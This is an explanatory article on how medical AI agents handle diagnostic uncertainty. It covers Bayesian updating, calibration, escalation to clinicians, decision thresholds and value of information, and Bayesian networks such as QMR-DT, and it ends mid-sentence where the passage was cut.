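# Uncertainty-aware decision making in medical AI agents

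## What is an uncertainty-aware medical agent?

A medical AI agent is a computer program that works through a patient's case in steps. It gathers findings, estimates which disease is likely, and chooses what to do next: ask the patient another question, order a test, give a diagnosis, start a treatment, or pass the case to a clinician. An agent is uncertainty-aware when that choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. The field draws on older work on probabilistic diagnosis, research into how machine learning models can estimate their own reliability, and reinforcement learning, which trains programs to act well over a series of steps. Most recent agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants.

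*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to replay a case with an agent called Decision2Care. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal, and the correct diagnosis was pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. From the written history alone, the agent gave embolism a probability of 0.05 and cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a probability of 0.89, although the gallbladder was gone. It raised the probability of embolism to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

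At a probability of 0.45, the diagnosis is uncertain, and the agent has several options. It can ask about breathlessness or a swollen leg. It can order the chest scan, which takes time and money and exposes the patient to radiation. It can commit, which means it stops gathering information and gives or acts on a diagnosis. Here, acting would mean giving anti-clotting drugs, which are risky for someone who has just had surgery. It can escalate by passing the decision to a clinician or requiring a confirming step before anything happens. Or it can abstain by declining to give a diagnosis. The best choice depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, so 0.45 may be too low to justify a risky drug but high enough to justify another scan.

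A classifier, which faces none of these choices, takes a fixed set of findings and returns a label with a probability, which in this case would have been cholecystitis at 0.89. An agent partly chooses which findings it sees. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA, an agent that questions a simulated patient whose answers come from a real patient's notes. MIRA has 11 tools, with more than 85,000 options, for ordering tests, prescribing drugs and scheduling operations in a simulated hospital record system. In appendicitis, it typically takes the history, reads the examination findings, orders blood tests and then imaging, starts medication, requests the operation and recommends admission.

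With this freedom, an agent can miss a finding because it never ordered the test that would reveal it, an error a classifier cannot make. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the LLMs of the time on 2,400 real abdominal cases in a simulated clinic. The models diagnosed significantly worse than physicians and did not follow diagnostic guidelines. Agents have improved a good deal since then. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.8% accuracy on the same four-disease benchmark.

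### Updating a belief

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the possible diseases, given the findings so far. Each new finding should shift the belief, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain kind of pain have a disease $D$. A test for it has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive in 90% of the people who have the disease) and a specificity of 80% (it is negative in 80% of those who do not). After a positive result,

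$$P(D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D) + P(+ \mid \text{no } D)\,P(\text{no } D)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, 180 also test positive, so only a third of the 270 positive results come from patients with the disease. A negative result is far more informative here because it lowers the probability of disease to 10 in 730, or 1.4%. The probability before the test matters as much as the test itself. If half the patients had the disease, a positive result would mean an 82% probability of disease.

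Decision2Care's model reads the updated case after each result and returns new probabilities, without carrying out this calculation explicitly. The probabilities still change roughly as they should. Across 546 emergency admissions, the average probability of the true disease rose from 0.68 on the history alone to 0.91 at the end of the work-up. The results changed the leading disease from wrong to right in about 124 cases per run, and from right to wrong in 4.

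### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability an agent assigns to its leading diagnosis being correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the diagnoses it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

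An agent's confidence scores can rank doubtful cases below safe ones and still be inaccurate as probabilities. This seems true of Decision2Care, which gave 277 of its 546 diagnoses a confidence below 0.70, although 210 of those 277 (76%) were correct. In a calibrated agent, that share would be under 70%. Bao and colleagues used the scores only to rank cases, and they write that a hospital would need to assess calibration in its own patients. Decision2Care at least erred on the side of caution. An agent that was right only 76% of the time when it reported 95% confidence would commit to many wrong diagnoses.

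### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated probability of 0.5 can represent quite different situations. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with early appendicitis who had the classic symptoms but a normal CT scan. Their agent made the right diagnosis with reduced confidence, which seems appropriate. The uncertainty is aleatoric because the available findings are not enough to settle the diagnosis, even for a model with ten times as much training.

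Now suppose a model has learned from thousands of adults but hardly any pregnant women, and a pregnant woman arrives with the same pain. The model can't reliably interpret her findings, even if they would be clear to an obstetrician. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more training data could reduce it.

A single probability cannot tell the two apart. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the point with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and thinks every possible bias equally likely, averages over the biases and also arrives at 1/2. A Bayesian model does the same with a patient $x$ and a diagnosis $y$:

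$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, h)\, dP(h \mid \mathcal{D}),$$

where each $h$ is one hypothesis about how findings relate to disease, and $P(h \mid \mathcal{D})$ is its weight after training on the data $\mathcal{D}$. The average hides any disagreement between the hypotheses. Five versions of a model might all put appendicitis at 0.5, or they might put it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 either way, and only the spread reveals that in the latter case the model does not know. For the same reason, as Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, explain, the ordinary output of an image classifier gives no sign that an X-ray lies outside the model's training experience. Detecting that takes a separate method.

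Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of an agent's uncertainty matters because a decision-maker can often refuse, wait, or do something to reduce the uncertainty instead of answering at once. The source may also matter to the clinician who takes over. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) proposes that an escalated case should come with a summary of the competing options when the case itself is ambiguous, and with no AI recommendation when the model has seen too few similar patients. This is a hypothesis about what clinicians will find appropriate, but a sensible one, because a recommendation based on too few similar patients could easily do more harm than no recommendation.

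Uncertainty caused by a missing test is harder to classify. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, a patient had a urinary tract infection but the record held no urine analysis, and the agent's diagnosis varied from one run to the next. More training data would not supply the missing result, so the uncertainty is aleatoric by the definitions above, yet a simple test might remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a new measurement can separate groups of patients that overlapped before, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the findings the model has. In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) call such gaps in a patient's data "epistemic", a common usage in medicine that often causes confusion.

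For an agent, how to respond to uncertainty matters more than what the uncertainty is called. Zikos and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 20% uncertainty. If one easily obtained blood value is missing, the system should request it. If the data are complete and the uncertainty comes from variation among patients, more tests are a waste. If the decision is about a high-risk cancer operation, the system should refer it to a human. They did not test this conceptual framework on patients or records, but it shows why an uncertainty score alone is not enough to decide what to do.

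### From belief to action

This last step can be described in terms from reinforcement learning. The state is the patient's condition. An action is anything the agent does, such as ordering a blood test or giving a drug, and the reward is a number that scores the result. In intensive care, according to the 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, the designer rewards the agent when the patient improves and penalises it when the patient gets worse or stays the same. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it knows. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward over the whole case. A test can therefore be worth ordering despite a small immediate penalty if it prevents a wrong diagnosis later. In diagnosis, the most important part of the state, the disease, is hidden, so the policy has to work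 from the belief instead.

A policy need not come from reinforcement learning. Decision2Care follows fixed rules. It takes the next step with the highest probability under its model, and it orders a blood test when the estimated probability that the test is needed is at least 0.5. This cut-off is the same for every blood test, regardless of the harm that missing its result might cause. Other designs account for that harm. The agent in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), for instance, estimates the loss it would risk by committing, and counts a missed severe disease more heavily than a missed mild one.

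An uncertainty-aware agent therefore has three parts. The belief holds the probability of each disease, the uncertainty estimate measures how far to trust those probabilities, and the policy uses both to choose an action. One of Decision2Care's confident errors shows why it helps to keep them separate. A patient had gallstone pancreatitis, but the agent never ordered the pancreatic enzyme blood tests on which that diagnosis usually rests. An ultrasound report then described the findings as compatible with acute cholecystitis. The agent's confidence in cholecystitis passed 0.70, the threshold for keeping a case, so it committed to that diagnosis. When Bao and colleagues added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the confidence fell to 0.62 and the case would have gone to a clinician. The belief was wrong with or without the test, but the policy's failure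 to order it kept the uncertainty estimate from flagging the error.

### Why caution must be selective

An agent that escalates every case never commits to a wrong diagnosis, but it is useless because clinicians still have to do all the work they did before. Poorly chosen rewards can produce such an agent. If it loses 1,000 points for an error and none for an escalation, its best policy is never to commit. Caution is useful when the agent escalates mainly the cases it would have got wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this role to a gatekeeper's, calling in a human where uncertainty has built up and letting routine work run by itself.

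Zhang and colleagues measured how close an agent can come to this. They ran their agent five times on each of 551 emergency cases and used agreement among the five diagnoses to measure its confidence. The agent kept cases with an agreement score of at least 0.90 and deferred the rest for review. The table compares the result with simpler policies; the figures for a random choice were calculated from the agent's overall error rate.

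| Policy | Cases kept | Wrong diagnoses among them | Correct diagnoses sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 551 | 52 | 0 |
| Keep 272 at random | 272 | about 26 | about 253 |
| Keep cases with agreement of at least 0.90 | 272 | 3 | 230 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 499 |

The agreement signal accounts for the drop from about 26 errors to 3. The review pile, shown in the last column, held 49 wrong diagnoses and 230 correct ones, so a clinician would check nearly five correct diagnoses for each error caught. Decision2Care, with a single run per case, kept 269 of 546 cases, including 4 errors, and flagged 67 wrong and 210 correct diagnoses, or about three correct ones for each error. Neither signal can catch every error. Five runs may agree on the same wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues found cases in which their agent had settled too early on a familiar diagnosis.

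A selectively cautious agent should also become more cautious when the evidence gets worse. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, Decision2Care kept only 4.2% of its cases, down from about half, but it was wrong in roughly one in six of those. Zhang and colleagues withheld the medical history from their simulated patient, which could then invent its answers. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and the agreement between runs also fell. The probability that the LLM assigned to its own diagnosis was a poorer guide to accuracy than this agreement. For pneumonia, it stayed above 0.90 and rose while accuracy declined.

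Both studies used old records from one Boston hospital, and no clinician took over the deferred cases, so it is unknown how many errors human review would have corrected. It probably would not have corrected all of them. When Ferber and colleagues gave board-certified physicians 311 emergency cases under the same conditions as MIRA, the physicians diagnosed 78.1% correctly and MIRA 87.8%. No agent had flagged those cases as doubtful, and a physician at the bedside has more information than a chat window and a chart provide. Still, counting every escalated error as corrected will overstate how safe a policy is.

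## How certain must a diagnosis be before the agent acts on it?

An agent should act on a diagnosis when the expected loss from acting is lower than the expected loss from not acting. Suppose an agent must either treat a patient for a disease or leave the patient alone, and no more tests are available. Treating a healthy patient costs 1 unit of harm, leaving a sick one untreated costs 9, and right decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is $p$,

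$$\text{expected loss from treating} = (1-p) \times 1, \qquad \text{expected loss from not treating} = p \times 9.$$

The two are equal when $1 - p = 9p$, so the action threshold is 10%. At a probability of 20%, treating has an expected loss of 0.8 and not treating 1.8, so the agent should treat even though the patient is probably healthy. At 5%, the losses are 0.95 and 0.45, and it should not. If needless treatment costs $C$ and the benefit of treating a sick patient is $B$, the threshold is

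$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + B} = \frac{1}{1 + B/C}.$$

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) explains that their model applies when a patient may have one disease, an effective treatment exists, and a physician has to choose whether to treat while the diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer defined $C$ as the difference in outcome between not treating and treating a healthy patient, and $B$ as the difference between treating and not treating a sick one. Because both are differences, a right decision can count as zero loss even if the patient still does badly.

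Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, uses the example of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and counts only short-term deaths. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients and a treated one 2%, so $B$ is 8 percentage points. Anti-clotting drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who have no clot, so $C$ is 1 point and the threshold is 1/9, or 11%. If recent surgery raised the harm of needless treatment to equal the benefit of treating a clot, the threshold would be 50%. The 0.45 that Decision2Care gave its surgical patient would be just below that.

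A less effective treatment also raises the threshold. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends the model to treatments that sometimes fail. With the losses of 1 and 9 above, a drug that works in only half of sick patients has a benefit of 4.5, and the agent should treat only once the probability of disease reaches 18%.

### When is a test worth doing?

Usually the agent can also gather more information. Suppose it can order the test from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. At a prior probability of 10%, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.90. If the agent tests first and treats only after a positive result, it misses 1 patient in 100 at a loss of 9 and needlessly treats 18 in 100 at a loss of 1. The expected loss falls to $0.01 \times 9 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.27$. The value of information is the difference, 0.63, before subtracting the cost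 of the test itself. In general, for actions $a$, diseases $d$ and possible results $r$,

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a E[L(a,d)] - E_r\Big[\min_a E[L(a,d) \mid r]\Big].$$

The expected value of a test's information is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve now, minus the average of the lowest expected losses it could achieve after seeing each possible result.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Loss without the test | Loss with the test | Value of the test |
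|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.235 | 0.215 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 66% | 5.1% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 98% | 53% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The test is worth most at the action threshold, where the agent has no reason to prefer either action. At a prior of 90% it is worth nothing, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 53%, still far above the 10% threshold, and the agent would treat anyway. An agent that chose tests only by how much they reduce its uncertainty might still order this one.

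Pauker and Kassirer dealt with testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived a "testing" threshold, below which the physician should do nothing, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the physician should treat without testing. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for a test with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$:

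$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,C}{(1-Sp)\,C + Se\,B}, \qquad p_{\text{test-treat}} = \frac{Sp\,C}{Sp\,C + (1-Se)\,B}.$$

With the numbers above, the thresholds are $0.2/8.3 = 2.4\%$ and $0.8/1.7 = 47\%$. A positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 2.4% to the action threshold of 10%, and a negative result lowers it from 47% to the same threshold. Below 2.4% or above 47%, no result can change the decision.

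The formulas leave out the harm and cost of the test. If these total 0.1 units, the band shrinks to between 3.6% and 41%, and if they total more than 0.63, the agent should never order the test. In Habbema's example, the test is venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye. Habbema assumes that it is always right but kills 0.2% of patients. It is worth that risk when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

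Fixing the sensitivity and specificity in advance can make the band too narrow. Many tests return a number, and the best cutoff for calling the result positive depends on the prior probability of disease. The agent should require a very high reading to treat when disease is unlikely, and a very low reading to withhold treatment when disease is likely. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this dependence on the prior leads to too little testing. An agent that can use the raw number should avoid the problem.

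An agent can include escalation in the same calculation by treating a clinician's review as another test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013) proposes a broader "decision threshold" that also covers referral to a higher level of care. If a review counts as a loss of 0.2 units and always settles the diagnosis, the agent should escalate when the probability of disease is between 2.2% and 80%. If the clinician is only as accurate as the test above, the range narrows to 4.8–35%, so an agent that wrongly assumes clinicians are always right will escalate too often.

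### Why a single confidence cut-off fails

A fixed cut-off such as Decision2Care's 0.70 applies only to the most likely diagnosis, but a less likely disease may be more dangerous. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and sending home someone with a heart attack is 99 times as harmful as keeping someone without one for heart tests. The agent should then order the tests when the probability of a heart attack is above 1%.

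| Patient | Acid reflux | Strained muscle | Heart attack | Cut-off of 0.70 | Loss from sending home | Loss from heart tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Commit to reflux | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.005 | Commit to reflux | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 | Escalate | 0.495 | 0.995 |

A and B have the same confidence in reflux, but only B should go home. The cut-off also escalates C, who could safely go home because the agent is unsure only about which of two harmless conditions is to blame. A higher cut-off would not solve the problem. At 0.90, the agent would still send home a patient with a 95% chance of reflux and a 5% chance of a heart attack, at an expected loss of 4.95. The agent should instead choose the action that minimises

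$$\sum_d P(d \mid \text{findings})\, L(a, d),$$

which uses the whole belief and a separate loss for each combination of action and disease. The agent in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, which weights missed diseases by their severity, follows this principle.

Clinicians already vary how certain they need to be before treating. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The threshold can also vary within a single disease. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians read hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis (TB), and chose to test, treat or do neither. For hospital patients with possible TB outside the brain, their choices implied a treatment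 threshold of 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if unstable. These choices were hypothetical and may not be the best ones, but a single threshold for TB could not reproduce them.

### Scoring an agent by net benefit

The action threshold can also measure how much good an agent does across many patients. Compared with treating nobody, each correctly treated patient (a true positive, $TP$) gains $B$, and each needlessly treated one (a false positive, $FP$) loses $C$. Dividing the total by $B$ and by the number of patients $n$ gives the net benefit:

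$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{C}{B} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

The last step follows from the threshold formula, since $C/B$ equals the odds at the threshold. In the running example, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine needless treatments do as much harm as one correct treatment does good.

If an agent gives the 90%/80% test to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and treats those who test positive, it treats 90 sick patients and 180 healthy ones. Its net benefit is $0.09 - 0.18/9 = 0.07$, which is as good as correctly treating 7 patients in every 100 and treating nobody needlessly. This also equals the earlier value of information, 0.63, divided by the 9 units of harm assigned to a missed disease. Treating everyone has a net benefit of $0.10 - 0.90/9 = 0$, the same as treating no one. Ranking the policies by accuracy would favor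 treating no one, which is right for 90% of these patients, over following the test, which is right for only 81% but prevents far more harm.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the method with a hypothetical model that predicts high-grade prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Below a threshold of 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone is better. Vickers and colleagues stop the plot at 20% because they think it unreasonable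 to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

### How miscalibration changes the decision

These calculations assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate. Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% chance of disease, but the agent reports 5%. With a threshold of 10%, it treats none of them, for an expected loss of $15 \times 9 = 135$. Treating all of them would have given an expected loss of 85. If the agent reports 12% when the true figure is 4%, it treats everyone, for an expected loss of 96 instead of the 36 from treating no one. But if it reports 60% when the true figure is 30%, the decision doesn't change, because both figures are above the threshold. An error matters here only when it moves the probability across the threshold, so a small error near the threshold can do more harm than a large one far from it.

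Under American guidelines, doctors consider preventive treatment for many adults whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5%. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (2019) found that three widely used models overestimate risk on average, which may make more people eligible for treatment. Overestimation does not affect whether people already over the threshold qualify, although it might affect their dose. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) still found a tendency to overestimate risk in most of its comparisons.

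A model can rank patients well and still make these errors. The area under the curve (AUC), a common score for medical models, measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and probably refuse a biopsy. A poorly calibrated model can therefore be less useful than a well-calibrated one with a lower AUC, as *Calibration* (2019) also argues. Decision2Care's confidence scores would need recalibration before an agent could safely compare them with an action threshold.

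### Who decides how bad each mistake is?

The main practical objection to calculating a threshold is that nobody knows the right losses. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people understand probabilities poorly and have difficulty measuring how good or bad an outcome is. Calculated thresholds can also look implausible to clinicians. For TB, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated thresholds of about 2% to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In a survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, but the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%. Adding cost and regret raised it only to 11.9%. Clinicians seem to give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they allow by not treating. It is hard to say whether this is a bias or a legitimate moral view, and we can't use the threshold formula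 to decide.

Still, any cut-off implies a ratio between the two losses, even if nobody chose one. A hospital that lets an agent start a treatment at 70% probability counts a needless treatment as 2.3 times as bad as a missed disease. It seems better to state the ratio openly, so that clinicians and patients can challenge it. The ratio can be a range. In Habbema's example, if the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the harm of needless treatment, the threshold lies between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6. An agent could decide by itself when the probability is outside that range and escalate when it is inside, because the decision then depends on the disputed ratio.

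Patients also differ in what they fear. Pauker and McNeil (1981) combined patients' attitudes with survival data and showed that these attitudes can have a major effect on which treatment is worth more. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, put them into the threshold directly:

$$P_t = \frac{RV_H \times H}{RRR \times M}.$$

Here $H$ is the risk of harm from treatment, $M$ is the risk of a bad outcome if the disease goes untreated, and $RRR$ is the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. $RV_H$ is the weight the patient gives to the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. If $H$ is 2%, $M$ is 20% and treatment prevents half the bad outcomes, the threshold is 20% for a patient who weighs the two harms equally and 60% for one who gives the harm of treatment three times the weight. An agent could use the same estimate of the disease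 for both patients, but someone would have to ask each patient how they weigh the harms.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using this threshold when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had a clot may be deciding whether to keep taking anti-clotting drugs to prevent another. Using the risk of a new clot as both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated would count that risk twice. They instead treat the patient's predisposition as certain and compare the risk of recurrence with $RV_H \times H / RRR$, which is 4% with the figures above and equal weights. An agent that used the earlier threshold here could withhold a drug the patient needs.

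A deeper objection is that some harms may not fit on a common scale. Habbema avoids this difficulty by counting only deaths, but many treatments lengthen life while making it worse. The threshold rests on expected utility theory, which assumes that the decision-maker can rank all possible outcomes. Gouvernet and colleagues doubt that this is always possible in medicine, and suggest that the method is easier to accept for public health programmes than for individual patients. However, the threshold requires only the ratio between two harms, not a complete scale of human welfare. A patient who can say how many unnecessary biopsies would be worth one early cancer diagnosis has supplied that ratio. A patient choosing between infertility and a small risk of death may not be able to, and an agent shouldn't make that choice for them by using an average.

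## How does a graphical model turn findings into probabilities of disease?

To use an action threshold, an agent needs a probability to compare with it. The agent can calculate this probability with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows usually run from diseases to the findings they cause. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, where its parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Physicians can often estimate what proportion of patients with pneumonia have a fever, and the network uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a patient with a fever has pneumonia.

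Suppose a patient may have a pulmonary embolism ($E$), pneumonia ($N$), both or neither. Either disease can cause breathlessness ($B$). Pneumonia also makes a fever ($F$) more likely, and embolism makes a swollen leg ($S$) more likely, because the clot usually comes from a leg vein. The probability of any combination of these five variables is

$$P(E,N,B,F,S) = P(E)\,P(N)\,P(B \mid E,N)\,P(F \mid N)\,P(S \mid E).$$

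This factorisation has one term for each variable given its parents. Five yes-or-no variables would otherwise need 31 separate probabilities, but the factorisation needs only 10 because every missing arrow is an assumption of independence. Here, for instance, embolism has no effect on fever, which is a simplification.

Suppose 10% of such patients have an embolism and 20% have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, and a swollen leg occurs in 40% of patients with an embolism and 5% of those without one. The table shows the prior probability of each combination of diseases multiplied by the probability of the findings given that combination.

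| Embolism | Pneumonia | Prior | Chance of breathlessness | Prior × breathlessness | × fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.0720 | 0.0072 |
| Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.0656 | 0.0066 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.0990 | 0.0792 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.0182 | 0.0146 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.2548 | 0.1075 |

The probability of embolism in a breathless patient is the sum of the two rows with embolism divided by the total, or $(0.0656 + 0.0182)/0.2548 = 33\%$. The same calculation gives 46% for pneumonia.

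If the patient also has a fever, the probability of pneumonia rises to 87% and that of embolism falls to 20%. No arrow joins fever and embolism, and if the agent knew nothing about the patient's breathing, a fever would leave embolism at its prior of 10%. But when the patient is breathless, a fever makes pneumonia a more likely cause, so the breathlessness becomes weaker evidence of a clot. Statisticians call this explaining away. It rarely rules a disease out, and even if pneumonia were certain, the breathlessness would still put embolism at 16%. With the 10% action threshold from the earlier example, the agent should still treat for a clot.

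A swollen leg then raises the probability of embolism to 66% and lowers the probability of pneumonia to 77%. These add up to more than 100% because the patient can have both.

### Noisy-OR and the size of the network

The chances of breathlessness in the table follow a rule called noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of causing the finding, and the finding is absent only if every possible cause fails:

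$$P(B = 0 \mid E, N) = (1-\lambda)(1-q_E)^{E}(1-q_N)^{N}.$$

Here $E$ and $N$ are 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. Embolism alone causes breathlessness with probability $q_E = 0.8$, and pneumonia alone does so with probability $q_N = 0.5$. The "leak" $\lambda = 0.1$ is the probability that something outside the network causes it. For a patient with both diseases, the chance of no breathlessness is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.09$, so the chance of breathlessness is 0.91, as in the table.

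With two diseases, noisy-OR needs only one fewer probability than a full table, but the table doubles in size with each extra disease. For a finding with ten possible causes, a full table needs 1,024 probabilities and noisy-OR needs 11. Noisy-OR assumes that causes act independently and can only make a finding more likely, so a disease that suppresses fever by weakening the immune system would need a different rule.

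Researchers at Stanford could hardly have built QMR-DT, a network for internal medicine based on an existing diagnostic program, without this saving. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013) describes a version with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, or about ten possible causes per finding. (Most of the papers on these early systems first appeared between 1989 and 1999 and went online much later.) The older program rated how often each disease produces each finding on a scale from 1 to 5, and one of its developers translated the ratings into probabilities of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. The prior probabilities came from about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, so an agent in a general practice would need lower priors for many serious diseases.

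### Why exact answers were out of reach

The small network has four combinations of diseases to add up, while QMR-DT has $2^{534}$. Shwe and Cooper calculate that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than $10^{144}$ years to work through them one by one.

*A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013) describes a much faster method, Quickscore. Under noisy-OR, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease. The sum over all combinations of diseases then splits into a short sum for each disease, so absent findings add very little computation. The probability that a finding is present is one minus such a product. With $m$ positive findings, multiplying out these differences gives $2^m$ terms, so each additional positive finding doubles the work. Inference with nine positive findings took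 less than a minute on a Macintosh II.

Difficult patients have more than nine positive findings. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, took 48 hard cases from hospital teaching conferences, with a median of 36 positive findings, and estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. They replaced the exact term for some of the positive findings with a simpler bound that splits by disease, and handled the rest exactly. In the four cases small enough to calculate exactly, the approximation took under a second, compared with 27 seconds for the exact calculation. A physician would have had to read only the first 23 diseases on the approximate list to find all 20 that the exact calculation ranked highest.

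This test checked the arithmetic by comparing the approximate answers with the network's exact answers, which may be wrong about the patient. Shwe and Cooper also compared the output with the true diagnoses, but in only two cases. In one, the three true diseases took the top three places. In the other, the five true diseases ranked 2nd, 4th, 19th, 61st and 211th. The disease ranked 211th was secondary pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the lung arteries caused by another disease. The network gave it a probability of 0.00066 and gave the primary form, which has no such cause, 0.99. The patient also had mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that can cause the secondary form, but QMR-DT has no arrows between diseases and so could not take this link into account.

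The records also did not match the model's assumptions. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) estimates that a patient drawn from QMR-DT should have at least ten times as many negative findings as positive ones, yet the test cases list similar numbers of each. It infers that positive findings are much more likely to be recorded than negative ones. Treating an unmentioned finding as unknown therefore discards evidence that it was probably absent.

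Faster inference has since allowed larger networks. *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes one for a medical messaging service. Its developers planned to extend the network to about 40,000 conditions.

### Pathfinder and the cost of asking an expert

Pathfinder, a system that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue samples, avoided having to consider combinations of diseases by assuming that each sample has exactly one. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (2013) justifies this assumption on the grounds that two diseases almost always occupy different lymph nodes or different regions of the same node, which the user can examine separately. Getting the probabilities was harder, because Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and 100 findings, and many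 of the findings depend on one another.

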